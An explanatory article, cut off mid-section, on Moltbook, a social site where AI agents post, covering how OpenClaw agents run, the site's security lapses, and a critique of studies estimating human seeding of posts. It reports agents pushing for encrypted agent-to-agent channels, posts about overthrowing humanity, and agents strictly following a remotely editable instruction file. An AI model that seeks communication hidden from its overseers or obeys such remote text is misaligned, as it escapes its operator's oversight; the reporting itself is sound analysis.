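# Agent-only social platforms and the norms that form on them

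## What Moltbook is and how agents take part in it

An agent-only social platform is a website on which AI agents write the posts and people may only read them. Moltbook, the largest and most studied such site, looks and works much like Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and described it as a "third space" for agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026). Within days agents were posting about a religion, "Crustafarianism", and about their own memory and identity, and observers began to wonder whether the agents were building a culture. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) analysed the site's first twelve days. They declined to say how much of this came from the agents and how much from people prompting them, because it cannot be determined from the public posts. The question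 has some practical importance because many of the same agents also answer email and write code for their owners.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it can draft a message to book a table but can't send it. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. The software passes text to the model, and the model's reply may contain a call to a tool, such as one that opens a file or fetches a web page. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text, and passes everything back to the model. This loop can repeat many times without a person typing anything. The person who sets up an agent and is responsible for it is its operator, though posts on Moltbook usually say "my human".

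Most of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. On 30 January, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw was two months old and had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw runs all day on the operator's computer, and the operator talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app.

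Compared with an ordinary chatbot, an OpenClaw agent has tools, a memory that outlasts the conversation, and a timer. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is in a folder of plain text files. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists these files. MEMORY.md holds what the agent should know long term, and HEARTBEAT.md holds its recurring chores. SOUL.md describes its personality under the headings Core Truths, Boundaries and Vibe (*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, 2026). OpenClaw includes this text in every call to the model. Because SOUL.md is only text, the model will probably follow a line in it against sharing private data, but no code enforces that line.

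Operators can also install skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, for doing something new. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reported more than 5,700 skills on ClawHub, where users share them. Agents access Moltbook through a skill as well.

### What an agent finds on Moltbook

To sign an agent up, the operator sends it a message with a link to SKILL.md, the instruction file on Moltbook's server. The agent downloads this and a few companion files, then registers through the site's API, the interface that lets programs use the site. It receives a key that works like a password and sends its operator a link. The operator then confirms ownership by email and with a public post on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the registration call needs no authentication, so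 an account can exist before anyone has confirmed ownership of it.

Agents post in submolts, topic communities like Reddit's subreddits, with names such as m/todayilearned and m/blesstheirhearts. Each submolt has an owner and may have moderators, who can pin or feature posts. Other agents comment on posts and vote them up or down, and the feed can be sorted by Hot, New or Top. The votes an agent receives count toward its karma, a running score. Agents can also follow one another and send private messages.

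Some of the posts are practical. Willison quotes an agent whose operator had connected it to an Android phone. The agent opened Google Maps as a test, then scrolled through TikTok, and its post linked to a setup guide that Willison found useful. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post from a family physician's agent, which had turned a daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the doctor's commute. Willison described much of the rest as science fiction slop.

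### One visit, step by step

An agent that has joined Moltbook can take part while its operator is asleep. When OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, goes off, the program sends the model a fixed message in the place where the operator's messages normally go. OpenClaw's documentation gives the default wording as an order to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. The model also receives SOUL.md, the other standing files and, unless the operator has changed the settings, its conversation with the operator. So by default, the agent does its Moltbook tasks in the same session in which its operator might have asked about next week's flights.

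One of the chores is in HEARTBEAT.md because of an instruction in SKILL.md. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent must fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it. The file on the operator's machine only points to Moltbook. The one on the server contains the actual checklist, and Moltbook's staff can rewrite it at any time. One edit can change what tens of thousands of agents do on their next visit. Willison saw the danger at once and hoped the owner would never turn on the users or lose control of the site.

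The agent follows the checklist and requests the feed using the addresses in SKILL.md. The posts are added to the model's input, alongside the persona and the operator's messages. OpenClaw has no separate component that judges which posts deserve an answer. The model generates a comment, a vote, a new post or nothing in response to all of this text, so the wording of the checklist matters. Early versions of Moltbook's instructions urged agents to "be the friend who shows up". Around 1 March 2026, Moltbook replaced the eight-step list with a four-step one, put replies to comments on the agent's own posts first, and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while".

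To publish, an agent sends its key, a title, a text and the name of a submolt to the API. From 31 January the site limited each agent to 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. From 8 February it limited newcomers to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours.

At the end of a visit, the agent records the time and may save something it has read to its memory files. Agents on OpenClaw can therefore keep memories between sessions, although Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory. Zhang and colleagues document both the files and an optional step in which a model decides what to save before OpenClaw compresses an old conversation. If nothing needs the operator's attention, the model replies with a fixed code and OpenClaw suppresses the message, so the operator sees nothing in the chat even if the agent wrote on Moltbook.

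Published accounts disagree about how often agents visit Moltbook, mostly because two timers are involved. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) records the same defaults. Moltbook's instructions separately set a minimum gap between visits. Willison's 30 January copy of them gave four hours or more, so an agent on default settings woke about eight times for each visit. On 5 February Moltbook cut the gap to 30 minutes, so every waking could then be a visit. Schlicht said in January that agents check in about every half hour, which fits OpenClaw's timer, but Moltbook's instructions did not match it until a week later. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* still gives four hours, and cites a finding by Eziz that the rhythm did not show up reliably in posting times. It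 might not show up because operators can change the interval, restrict it to certain hours or tell an agent to post at any moment, and because OpenClaw skips a scheduled waking when the agent is busy.

### The site's first ten months

Moltbook's front page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, two days after launch, and the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. On 31 January, 404 Media revealed that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post in its name. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found he could also edit existing posts and read agents' private messages. The same data showed that far fewer people than agents were behind the accounts. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, and reset every agent's key. An agent's name on a post from those first days is therefore weak evidence that the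 agent wrote it.

Moltbook then received a large amount of spam. Chen and colleagues compared copies of the site from 9 and 16 February and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between. Most were token-minting messages, which are short machine-readable lines that an agent posts to claim units of a cryptocurrency. These messages made up most of the 57,113 new posts on 9 February.

In February, Moltbook also tried to keep people out by introducing a reverse CAPTCHA. Before posting, an agent must solve a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text, faster than a person could decipher it. Reports of the test date from 18 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in the instruction file of 25 February. A person can easily get round it by writing a post and having a script pass the puzzle to a language model. A correct answer therefore proves that a model was involved at some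 point, but not that an agent chose to post.

On 10 March Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. DW (2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. In its statement, Meta praised the founders' idea of an "always-on directory" that connects agents. The site was still active in late 2026.

Moltbook's size is surprisingly hard to state. The table compares the site's own figures with researchers' counts, including those from *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) and the October revision of a study by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

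| Date (2026) | Who counted | Agents | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Moltbook, copied by Willison | 32,912 registered | 3,130 | 22,046 |
| Mid-February | Moltbook, copied by Chen and colleagues | over 2.8 million registered | over 1.5 million | over 12 million |
| To 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 that posted | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| To 16 March | *Do AI Agents Gossip?* | not given | 2,126,738 | not given |
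| 6 June | Moltbook | 2,895,874 registered, 206,839 human-verified | not given | not given |
| October revision | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | about 185,000 active | over 4 million | 19 million |

Nearly all the agents registered in the first three weeks, and fewer than 100,000 joined between mid-February and June. By June, about one registered agent in fourteen had a verified owner. The number of agents that ever posted is of the same order of magnitude as the number verified, so "nearly three million agents" is a poor description of the community. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the busiest day was 11 February, with 33,790 active agents.

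The researchers' counts also disagree. On 16 February, Chen and colleagues collected all 236,104 posts the API would return, while Moltbook's front page showed more than 1.5 million. Their data contain around 4,000 posts a day for that week, but Zerhoudi and colleagues count up to 148,897 in a day for part of the same week. Token-minting messages probably explain much of the gap, because some crawls collected them and others ran after they had been deleted. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* excludes 449,161 posts, about a fifth of its total, because they were messages of this kind or were in submolts with hardly any comments. Any percentage reported for Moltbook's posts therefore depends on which posts the study counted.

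### Forerunners and imitators

Moltbook had predecessors. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town and gave one the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and some attended. Chirper, which opened the same year, is a Twitter-like site where people describe a character and a language model posts as it. Moltbook added agents that run on their owners' computers and also do other work. Imitators followed within weeks. Zhang and colleagues list MoltX and Clawk as counterparts of X, 4claw and AgentChan of 4chan, MoltOverflow of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and Shellmates of the dating app Tinder. On RentAHuman, agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. One directory, Moltiverse, listed more than 50 such sites by February. Researchers have studied Moltbook almost exclusively.

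### What would count as a norm

Reports about Moltbook use the words culture, custom and norm loosely. Philosophers have more exact definitions, and the difference between them matters here.

David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Somebody had to ring back, and if both parties tried, both got a busy signal. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back while the other waits. For Lewis, a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention when nearly everyone conforms to it and expects the others to, and each prefers to conform provided the others do. There must also be another rule that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead, as "the person called rings back" would have in Oberlin.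 Lewis also requires that all this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

A convention of this kind largely needs no enforcement, because people who break it mostly inconvenience themselves. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) deals with the harder case in which individuals are tempted to do something else, as when someone in a hurry sees a long queue. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A simpler working definition, limited to what can be observed, is that a norm is a convention that members also hold one another to by correcting departures from it. This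 definition drops Bicchieri's requirement of a conflict of interest, which would be hard to establish for agents whose interests are in doubt.

Both accounts rest on beliefs and preferences, and nobody can read an agent's expectations off a forum post. Three questions about behaviour can stand in for them:

1. Do agents act alike?
2. Do they act alike because other agents do?
3. When an agent departs from the pattern, do other agents correct it, and does the correction have an effect?

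A shared habit needs only the first yes, a convention needs the first two, and a norm needs all three.

Counts can show that agents act alike, but it is far harder to show that they do so because of one another. Moltbook's agents may act alike because they share a few underlying models, similar training text, and the same instruction files from the same server. For example, the submolt m/general holds 63.4% of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, even though agents had thousands of other submolts to choose from. But in all 41 archived copies of the instruction files that they examined, "general" is the only submolt that appears in the code examples. Agents that copied the example would have posted there without reading one another, and token-minting accounts then dumped their posts there. Convincing evidence of a convention would show an agent changing its behavior after other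 agents changed theirs, while the instructions stayed the same.

Claims that agents correct each other need the same care. A complaint in a comment thread is evidence of a norm only if the behaviour complained of then becomes rarer, either in the offender or in those who saw the exchange. The offender also has to come back and read the reply, which may be uncommon, since the median account's first and last visible actions in the site's first twelve days were 2.48 minutes apart. And the correction has to come from other members. Moltbook's owners deleted 57,093 posts in February, which clearly changed what agents found in their feeds but doesn't show that the agents objected to those posts.

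## How much of the behaviour people seeded

Many of Moltbook's agents write about "my human". They may have copied the phrase from one another, or people may have supplied it. Only copying between agents would count as evidence of a convention. People can seed, or influence, what agents post through persona files, direct prompts, posts written in an agent's name, the platform's suggestions, and the human writing in a model's training data.

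Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the behaviour people seeded. The most ambitious attempt at one is *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran on their own from agents that people were prompting. Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, concluded that people were behind most of Moltbook's famous themes. Some of the evidence for this is good, but the timing test is much weaker than its precise numbers suggest.

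### Five routes from people to posts

OpenClaw sends an agent's persona file, SOUL.md, to the model in every call, so an operator who writes "talk like a pirate" once will get pirate posts indefinitely. *Moltbook*, a post the blogger Scott Alexander wrote for Astral Codex Ten during Moltbook's first week, lists several such characters, including a pirate called Captain Clawd and a rabbi called OpenRabbi. Operators can also give an agent a character by accident. Alexander's earlier post, *Best Of Moltbook*, describes an agent whose Indonesian-speaking operator uses it to remind the family of prayer times. On Moltbook, it offered Islamic perspectives on other agents' posts about identity, and Alexander thought this outlook came from its job.

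Direct prompts affect one post or one visit. The Daily Dot reported that an X user had posted screenshots in which they told a bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity". Most prompts are probably vaguer. Alexander expected prompts to range from "post whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word. He searched X for operators discussing their prompts and found only four examples, including one agent that posted about its own prompt. Most were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He argued that people couldn't be dictating most of the site's content, because comments arrived too quickly for people to be writing them all. When he asked his own agent to take part, it wrote comments much like the others.

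A person can post on Moltbook in an agent's name without using a model, because the site accepts posts from anyone who has the agent's key. Reece Rogers of Wired got onto the site by copying the commands in the agents' instructions. While the site's database was open, people did not need a key of their own. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of the flaw, Moltbook stopped outsiders from editing posts on 1 February at 00:44 UTC.

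Moltbook also suggested topics in early copies of SKILL.md, including "share something you helped your human with today", advice on "a tricky problem", and discussions of life as an agent. The effect of such text seems to depend on where Moltbook puts it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist, and that daily posts halved after the checklist was redesigned around 1 March. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but the change was large and abrupt.

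Training data is the most indirect human influence, since it requires no action from an operator. Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and science fiction about AI. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) cites Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who said that an agent sent to Moltbook will write something that looks like a Reddit comment with AI tropes.

These routes affect the search for norms differently. Persona files and prompts vary by operator, so they should mostly make agents differ. Nearly all the agents share the platform's files and much of their training data, which can make thousands of them sound alike even if they never read one another's posts.

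### Owners and faked screenshots

The best-known evidence of human involvement is how few owners the agents have. Wiz found about 17,000 owners in the exposed database for 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner, and concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The average number of accounts per owner is misleading. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes all of them, the remaining half a million come to about 29 per owner. Accounts could also exist before anybody had claimed them. The ratio looks much lower among agents that posted. Li counted 55,932 of these by 10 February and identified 18,651 owner accounts on X, or about three posting agents per owner if those owners covered them all. The ratio also doesn't show who decided what to post, because owners may dictate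 every post or leave their agents to run on timers, however many agents they have.

The evidence about individual posts is more direct. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that doesn't exist (Live Science, *What is Moltbook?*). Alexander noticed the same pattern in Eudaemon_0, one of the site's most prominent agents, which campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app its operator had made. An MIT Technology Review investigation found that a post shared by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was written by a person posing as a bot (Business Today, 2026).

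All these examples come from the few posts that went viral. People choose which screenshots to share, and people with something to sell have a reason to fake alarming ones. The share of fakes is therefore probably much higher among viral posts than among the hundreds of thousands that nobody outside the site read. Stewart told Huamani that the content was likely a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a topic that a person had chosen.

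### Li's timing test

To get beyond individual cases, Li used the heartbeat, the timer that wakes OpenClaw agents. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, the argument goes, while a person prompts it at odd moments. Li collected every post from the launch to 10 February, 226,938 in all, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

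Dividing by the mean puts fast and slow posters on the same scale, so an agent that posts every hour and one that posts every six hours both score near zero if they keep to their schedules.

If an agent has gaps of 4, 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours, the mean is 4 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The squares of these differences average 0.02, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, or 0.14 hours. Dividing this by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.04. Another agent might have gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 22.5 hours because its operator plays with it for an evening and comes back the next day. Its mean is 6 hours, its standard deviation is about 9.5, and its CoV is about 1.6.

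Li left out comments, because agents may comment at any time in reaction to others, and dropped gaps of under a second between posts as duplicates. An agent needed at least five posts, which give four gaps, and 9,838 agents qualified. Li treated a coefficient of variation (CoV) in these gaps below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and classed anything in between as mixed. Of the classifiable agents, 15.3% were autonomous, 29.9% were mixed, and 54.8% were human-influenced.

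People often misquote the 54.8% figure as the share of Moltbook's bots that were really humans. Press reports encouraged this reading. Complex, for example, covering an earlier version of the paper, wrote that Li had found many humans writing in the character of their agents. Li's method can't detect that, because typing out a manifesto and telling an agent to go and look at Moltbook both disturb the agent's posting rhythm. The 54.8% is also a share only of the agents with five or more posts. It represents 5,387 agents, fewer than a tenth of those that posted at all. Li could not classify the 82% that posted fewer than five times.

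### What else makes an agent irregular

The heartbeat wakes an agent on a schedule, but on many visits the model then does nothing. Li's test assumes that the agent posts as regularly as it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, posts on four visits in a row, skips the next nine, and posts again. The gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours, with a mean of 13 hours, a standard deviation of 15.6 hours and a CoV of 1.2. The test would label this agent human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

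If an agent posts on a random fraction *p* of its visits, the CoV of its gaps tends toward √(1 − *p*). To score below 0.5, it must post on more than three quarters of its visits. One that posts on half scores about 0.71 and counts as mixed. Li's "autonomous" class is therefore closer to a class of agents that post nearly every time they wake.

Random skipping alone doesn't push the long-run score above 1. An agent also needs busy and quiet stretches, which can have many ordinary causes, such as an operator's laptop going to sleep. Moltbook added another cause on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, by cutting the minimum gap between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for 30 hours, as the instructions allowed, would have a CoV of 1.2.

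Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data collection in March, 99 had a CoV above 0.7, their cutoff for irregular. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, and about a quarter of all the gaps in the group were shorter than a second. No person types that fast, so they took the irregularity as evidence of automation, specifically of scripts that send a batch of messages and then pause. They counted comments, which Li excluded, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent can clearly have a high CoV without a person writing its messages.

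The test can also err in the other direction. A script that someone schedules to send advertising every half hour will have a very low CoV, so it will look autonomous. Li's data may include such a case. When Li grouped the posts by meaning, one of the groups with the highest share of "autonomous" authors, at 64%, consisted of messages about "CLAW Mint". Li describes these as technical discussions, but the name suggests the token-minting messages that flooded the site in February.

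### The outage as a natural experiment

Irregular timing might have other causes, so Li looked for independent checks, but their results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, dated 7 February and covering 91,792 posts, timing agreed with other signs of human involvement. Agents with very irregular timing more often belonged to X accounts with no followers (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular agents), and their posts scored about twice as high for signs of human influence, such as advertising. Li argued that if the timing measure were picking up random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

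Five days later, the second version had more than twice as many posts, and timing was no longer significantly associated with content (P = 0.20) or ownership (P = 0.42). Li now called the lack of association informative, arguing that the signals capture separate dimensions of human influence. That is possible, since an operator can schedule an advertisement, but by the first version's standard the result counts against the measure. A cruder content measure might explain part of the change. Li writes in the limitations section that no analysis by a language model was available for the larger dataset, although the methods section reports such an analysis for every post. The ownership check, which doesn't depend on that analysis, also failed.

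The share of human-influenced agents also rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. Li attributes this to leaving out comments and to the longer period. Raising the minimum number of posts probably contributed too. The first version accepted agents with only three posts. The CoV of two gaps, calculated as above, cannot exceed 1, so those agents could not have been labelled human-influenced however irregularly they posted.

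Without the other checks, the second version relies mainly on Moltbook's shutdown in early February. Moltbook reset every agent's key before reopening on 3 February, which gave Li a natural experiment (an outside event that might affect two groups differently). Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were running the irregular agents, since attentive operators would be the first to install new keys.

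The comparison uses the 36.9% from the older, smaller sample, but the second version's figure is 54.8%. The 87.7% would also need recalculating. The second version also reports that 47.9% of active agents were autonomous in the three days after the restart, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown. It attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents coming back first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. That explanation contradicts the one given for the 87.7%. It also can't be right if Moltbook had reset every key, because every agent would then have needed its operator's help.

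More basically, the outage itself counts as a gap between posts. Consider an agent that posts exactly every four hours for two days before a 44-hour shutdown and two days after it. It has 24 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, and its CoV is 1.4. Even an agent that kept this up from the launch to 10 February would score slightly over 1. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't describe removing the outage. If the outage stayed in, every agent that posted regularly on both sides of it probably looked human-influenced, and agents that returned quickly would look irregular whoever was running them. Including it would also explain much of the contradiction, because the three-day window with 47.9% autonomous agents begins after the restart.

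Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li reports 44 hours, but the methods section gives a start of 17:35 UTC on 31 January and an end of 13:25 on 3 February, which are almost 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February would give 44 hours. Li warns that errors may remain in the study, which took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools for the analysis.

### Where six viral themes began

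Li's conclusion about the famous posts rests on six themes. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post containing any of them, and looked up the timing of its author's posts. Li then compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li classified a theme as probably human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of posts had fallen by more than half.

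| Theme | Earliest post found (UTC) | First author's timing | Share of posts, before and after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | irregular | fell 2.48-fold | human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | 30 January, 01:01 | mixed (CoV 0.881) | 0.43% to 0.06% | human-seeded |
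| "My human" | not given | unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | not given | unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | mixed evidence |

Li stresses that none of the six trends began with a clearly autonomous agent, but chance could explain this. Li could classify only four of the six first authors, and only 15.3% of all classifiable agents counted as autonomous. If an account's posting rhythm were unrelated to whether it starts a trend, the chance of finding no autonomous agent among four would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The four dated posts also went up while the database was open and anyone could have posted from or edited those accounts, so an account's rhythm over the following two weeks is poor evidence of who wrote its first famous post.

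The first post to match a theme's keywords may not be the theme's origin. The consciousness keywords include "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated for a model and more consistent with careful human writing. But language models routinely write fluent comparisons between fields, and thousands of agents could have arrived at the subject of consciousness without seeing this post.

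Crustafarianism is a better case because it has a founding post, which included the words "The Church of Molt is open" and a count of 63 remaining prophet seats. Li takes the absurd humour and the exact number as signs of human authorship. The founding agent's operator says that it all happened "while I slept". Alexander reported this but doubted it, because agents at the time rarely kept any project going and this one lasted. He suspected either direct guidance or a standing prompt to keep working on the religion. The operator's account and the standing prompt could both be true, since an agent with such a prompt can keep working overnight.

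Anti-human posts drew some of the most worried press coverage, but they were rare. Before the shutdown, about one post in 230 contained one of the keywords Li used to identify them. The keywords include "humans are", so the count probably includes some friendly posts, and it will also miss hostile posts that use different words. After the restart, the share fell to about one in 1,700. Li interprets this 7.2-fold drop as a sign that the theme had depended on people, who now had to reconnect their agents.

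However, all six themes declined, possibly for the same reason. Advertising rose from 20.1% of posts before the shutdown to 28.0% just after it, and an influx of new kinds of posts reduces every other theme's share even if agents write as much about it as before. The share of anti-human posts fell only threefold in the first version of Li's paper, and the drop grew when the second version added five more days of posts. "My human", a theme that comes from the platform's instructions, fell more steeply than consciousness, cryptocurrency or Crustafarianism, yet Li doesn't attribute it to human seeding. A fall in share therefore isn't enough to show that people seeded a theme.

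Li's most convincing finding is about the origin of "my human", and it doesn't depend on timing. The instruction file told agents to share something they had helped "your human" with, and agents wrote about "my human", so the phrase could spread without agents copying one another. Only 2.5% of posts closely followed one of the three suggested topics, so the file seems to have spread a way of speaking much further than it spread the topics. Copying may have added to this later, because posts on the suggested topics received 38 upvotes on average, against fewer than 8 for the rest, and agents are most likely to read popular posts.

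### The comment farm and the fading of prompts

The strongest evidence of manipulation in Li's study is a group of four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments Li had collected by 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date were posted that day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They commented on new posts after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

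Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. The timing makes a common script very likely, but the comments varied more in content than those of ordinary agents, which Li concedes could point to several operators. After 5 February, the accounts almost stopped commenting, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%. A study of how Moltbook's agents reply to one another would get badly distorted results if it included that day without removing these accounts.

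Li also asked whether human influence survives once agents start replying to each other. The paper's abstract claims that this influence has a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads started by human-influenced agents, compared with 0.72 in threads started by autonomous agents. At those rates, about 30% and 38% would remain after each level of replies. But the example behind these figures is word count. Posts by human-influenced agents averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those replies 16. Comments are usually shorter than posts on any forum, whoever wrote the post, so much of the decay may only reflect that difference.

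The curve also fits badly, because the averages for autonomous agents were 67, 68 and 38 words, and a curve that only goes down cannot pass through all three points. Li had 267 threads deep enough to use. The first version reported nearly identical declines for both kinds of thread and a single half-life of 0.65. To measure how long a person's influence lasts, a study would have to track something the person introduced, such as an unusual claim, and check whether it still appears several replies later.

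### Imitation and acting

Some sceptics of Moltbook argue that people were directing the agents. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called the site "AI theater", and Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes his article's judgment that even posts by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", from setup to publishing. He is right about setup but goes too far about publishing. An agent on default settings can wake, read and post while its operator is asleep, and the operator may never have mentioned the subject of the post.

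The other argument, that the agents are imitating their training data, holds even if no operator interferes. Willison told The New York Times that the agents were only acting out plots from the science fiction they had been trained on. The Economist suggested that they seem reflective because the models have learned from many human conversations on social media. Fortune (2026) applied the idea to the posts about secret languages. People on Reddit often offer to continue in private messages, so bots that ask for a private channel may only be imitating them.

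This explanation is almost certainly correct about where the agents' language comes from. It is harder to test as an explanation of the whole site, because it fits nearly anything an agent might write. A model trained on Reddit can produce the same complaint about spam whether or not there is any spam.

Alexander accepted that agents imitate Redditors and asked how much this matters. His example is a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair who does whatever a real barbarian would do, until he has recruited a horde, robbed the bank and overthrown the mayor. By then, it makes no practical difference whether he is acting. By the same reasoning, an agent that pretends to write a program and produces one that runs has written a program.

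He therefore set aside whether agents mean what they say and proposed two tests. The first is whether a post has real causes. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, does the project exist, and would the agent complain less if the work were going well? The second is whether a post has real effects. If agents' religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do they stop using them in their ordinary work that day?

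Some posts do well on the first test. An agent called Emma told a story from the previous year about its operator, and other agents doubted it. Alexander found that the operator had told the same story on Reddit eight months earlier, and had also called the assistant Emma. He couldn't work out how the agent knew the story. It might have had access to old records, or its operator might have suggested the post, so even a true story may not show whether a person seeded the post. Another agent, thanking one of its fellows for a tip, said it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, which no agent of the time could have done.

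After the first weekend, Alexander's verdict on the second test was "not too real yet". Agents had founded religions and political movements and called a labour strike for 1 March, but almost none of these had any members besides the founder or one or two agents that had promised to help. He thought this was because the models could then manage tasks of only about four hours, and he expected it to change as they improved.

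His tests are useful for studying norms because they don't require a norm to have begun with the agents. A habit that an operator planted can still become a convention if other agents keep it up because they see one another doing it. Crustafarianism could have started as one person's joke and still have become a convention. Applying the tests requires evidence that other agents took up the habit, so it matters how many agents are actually involved.

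Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, checked this for one theme that looks collective, posts whose authors speak for AI agents as a group. They used a language model to code 1,706 posts from April and May. A post counted as a strong identity claim if its author spoke as or for AI agents and it met at least two further conditions, such as describing a shared situation or saying what agents are owed. Of 227 authors in the main analysis, only 26 made such a claim. Two authors wrote 44% of the claims, and five wrote 62%. The coding was fairly uncertain, as a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had coded as strong claims. Cha and Kim say they don't know why those few authors wrote this way. A few very active accounts whose prompts or training favoured such language would have produced the same data.

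## How language models settle on conventions in experiments

A habit that many Moltbook agents share has several possible causes, and nobody can rerun the site with one of them removed. Laboratory experiments can come close to that. The experimenter gives every agent the same prompt, controls what each one sees of the others, and repeats the run dozens of times to see whether the group reaches the same convention each time.

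The agents in these experiments are much simpler than Moltbook's. They have no tools, files or operators. Each is a series of calls to a language model, with a short record of the agent's past encounters pasted into the prompt.

### The naming game

The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in Science Advances in 2025. It used the naming game, which researchers had already run with human volunteers and simple simulated agents.

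In each turn, a program picks two of 24 agents at random. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in shuffled order and a record of both players' choices and the points from its last five encounters. Each then picks a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. There is no reward for agreement across the whole group. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points. It describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a population or that its partner keeps changing.

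At first, most pairs chose different letters. Several letters stayed about equally popular until one became more common, and soon every agent was using it. This happened with all four models tested, which were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but Llama 2 had a shared letter by population round 15. If a population round is as many pairings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, that is 360 pairings, or about 30 turns per agent. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on a letter in a similar number of rounds.

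### How a small lead grows

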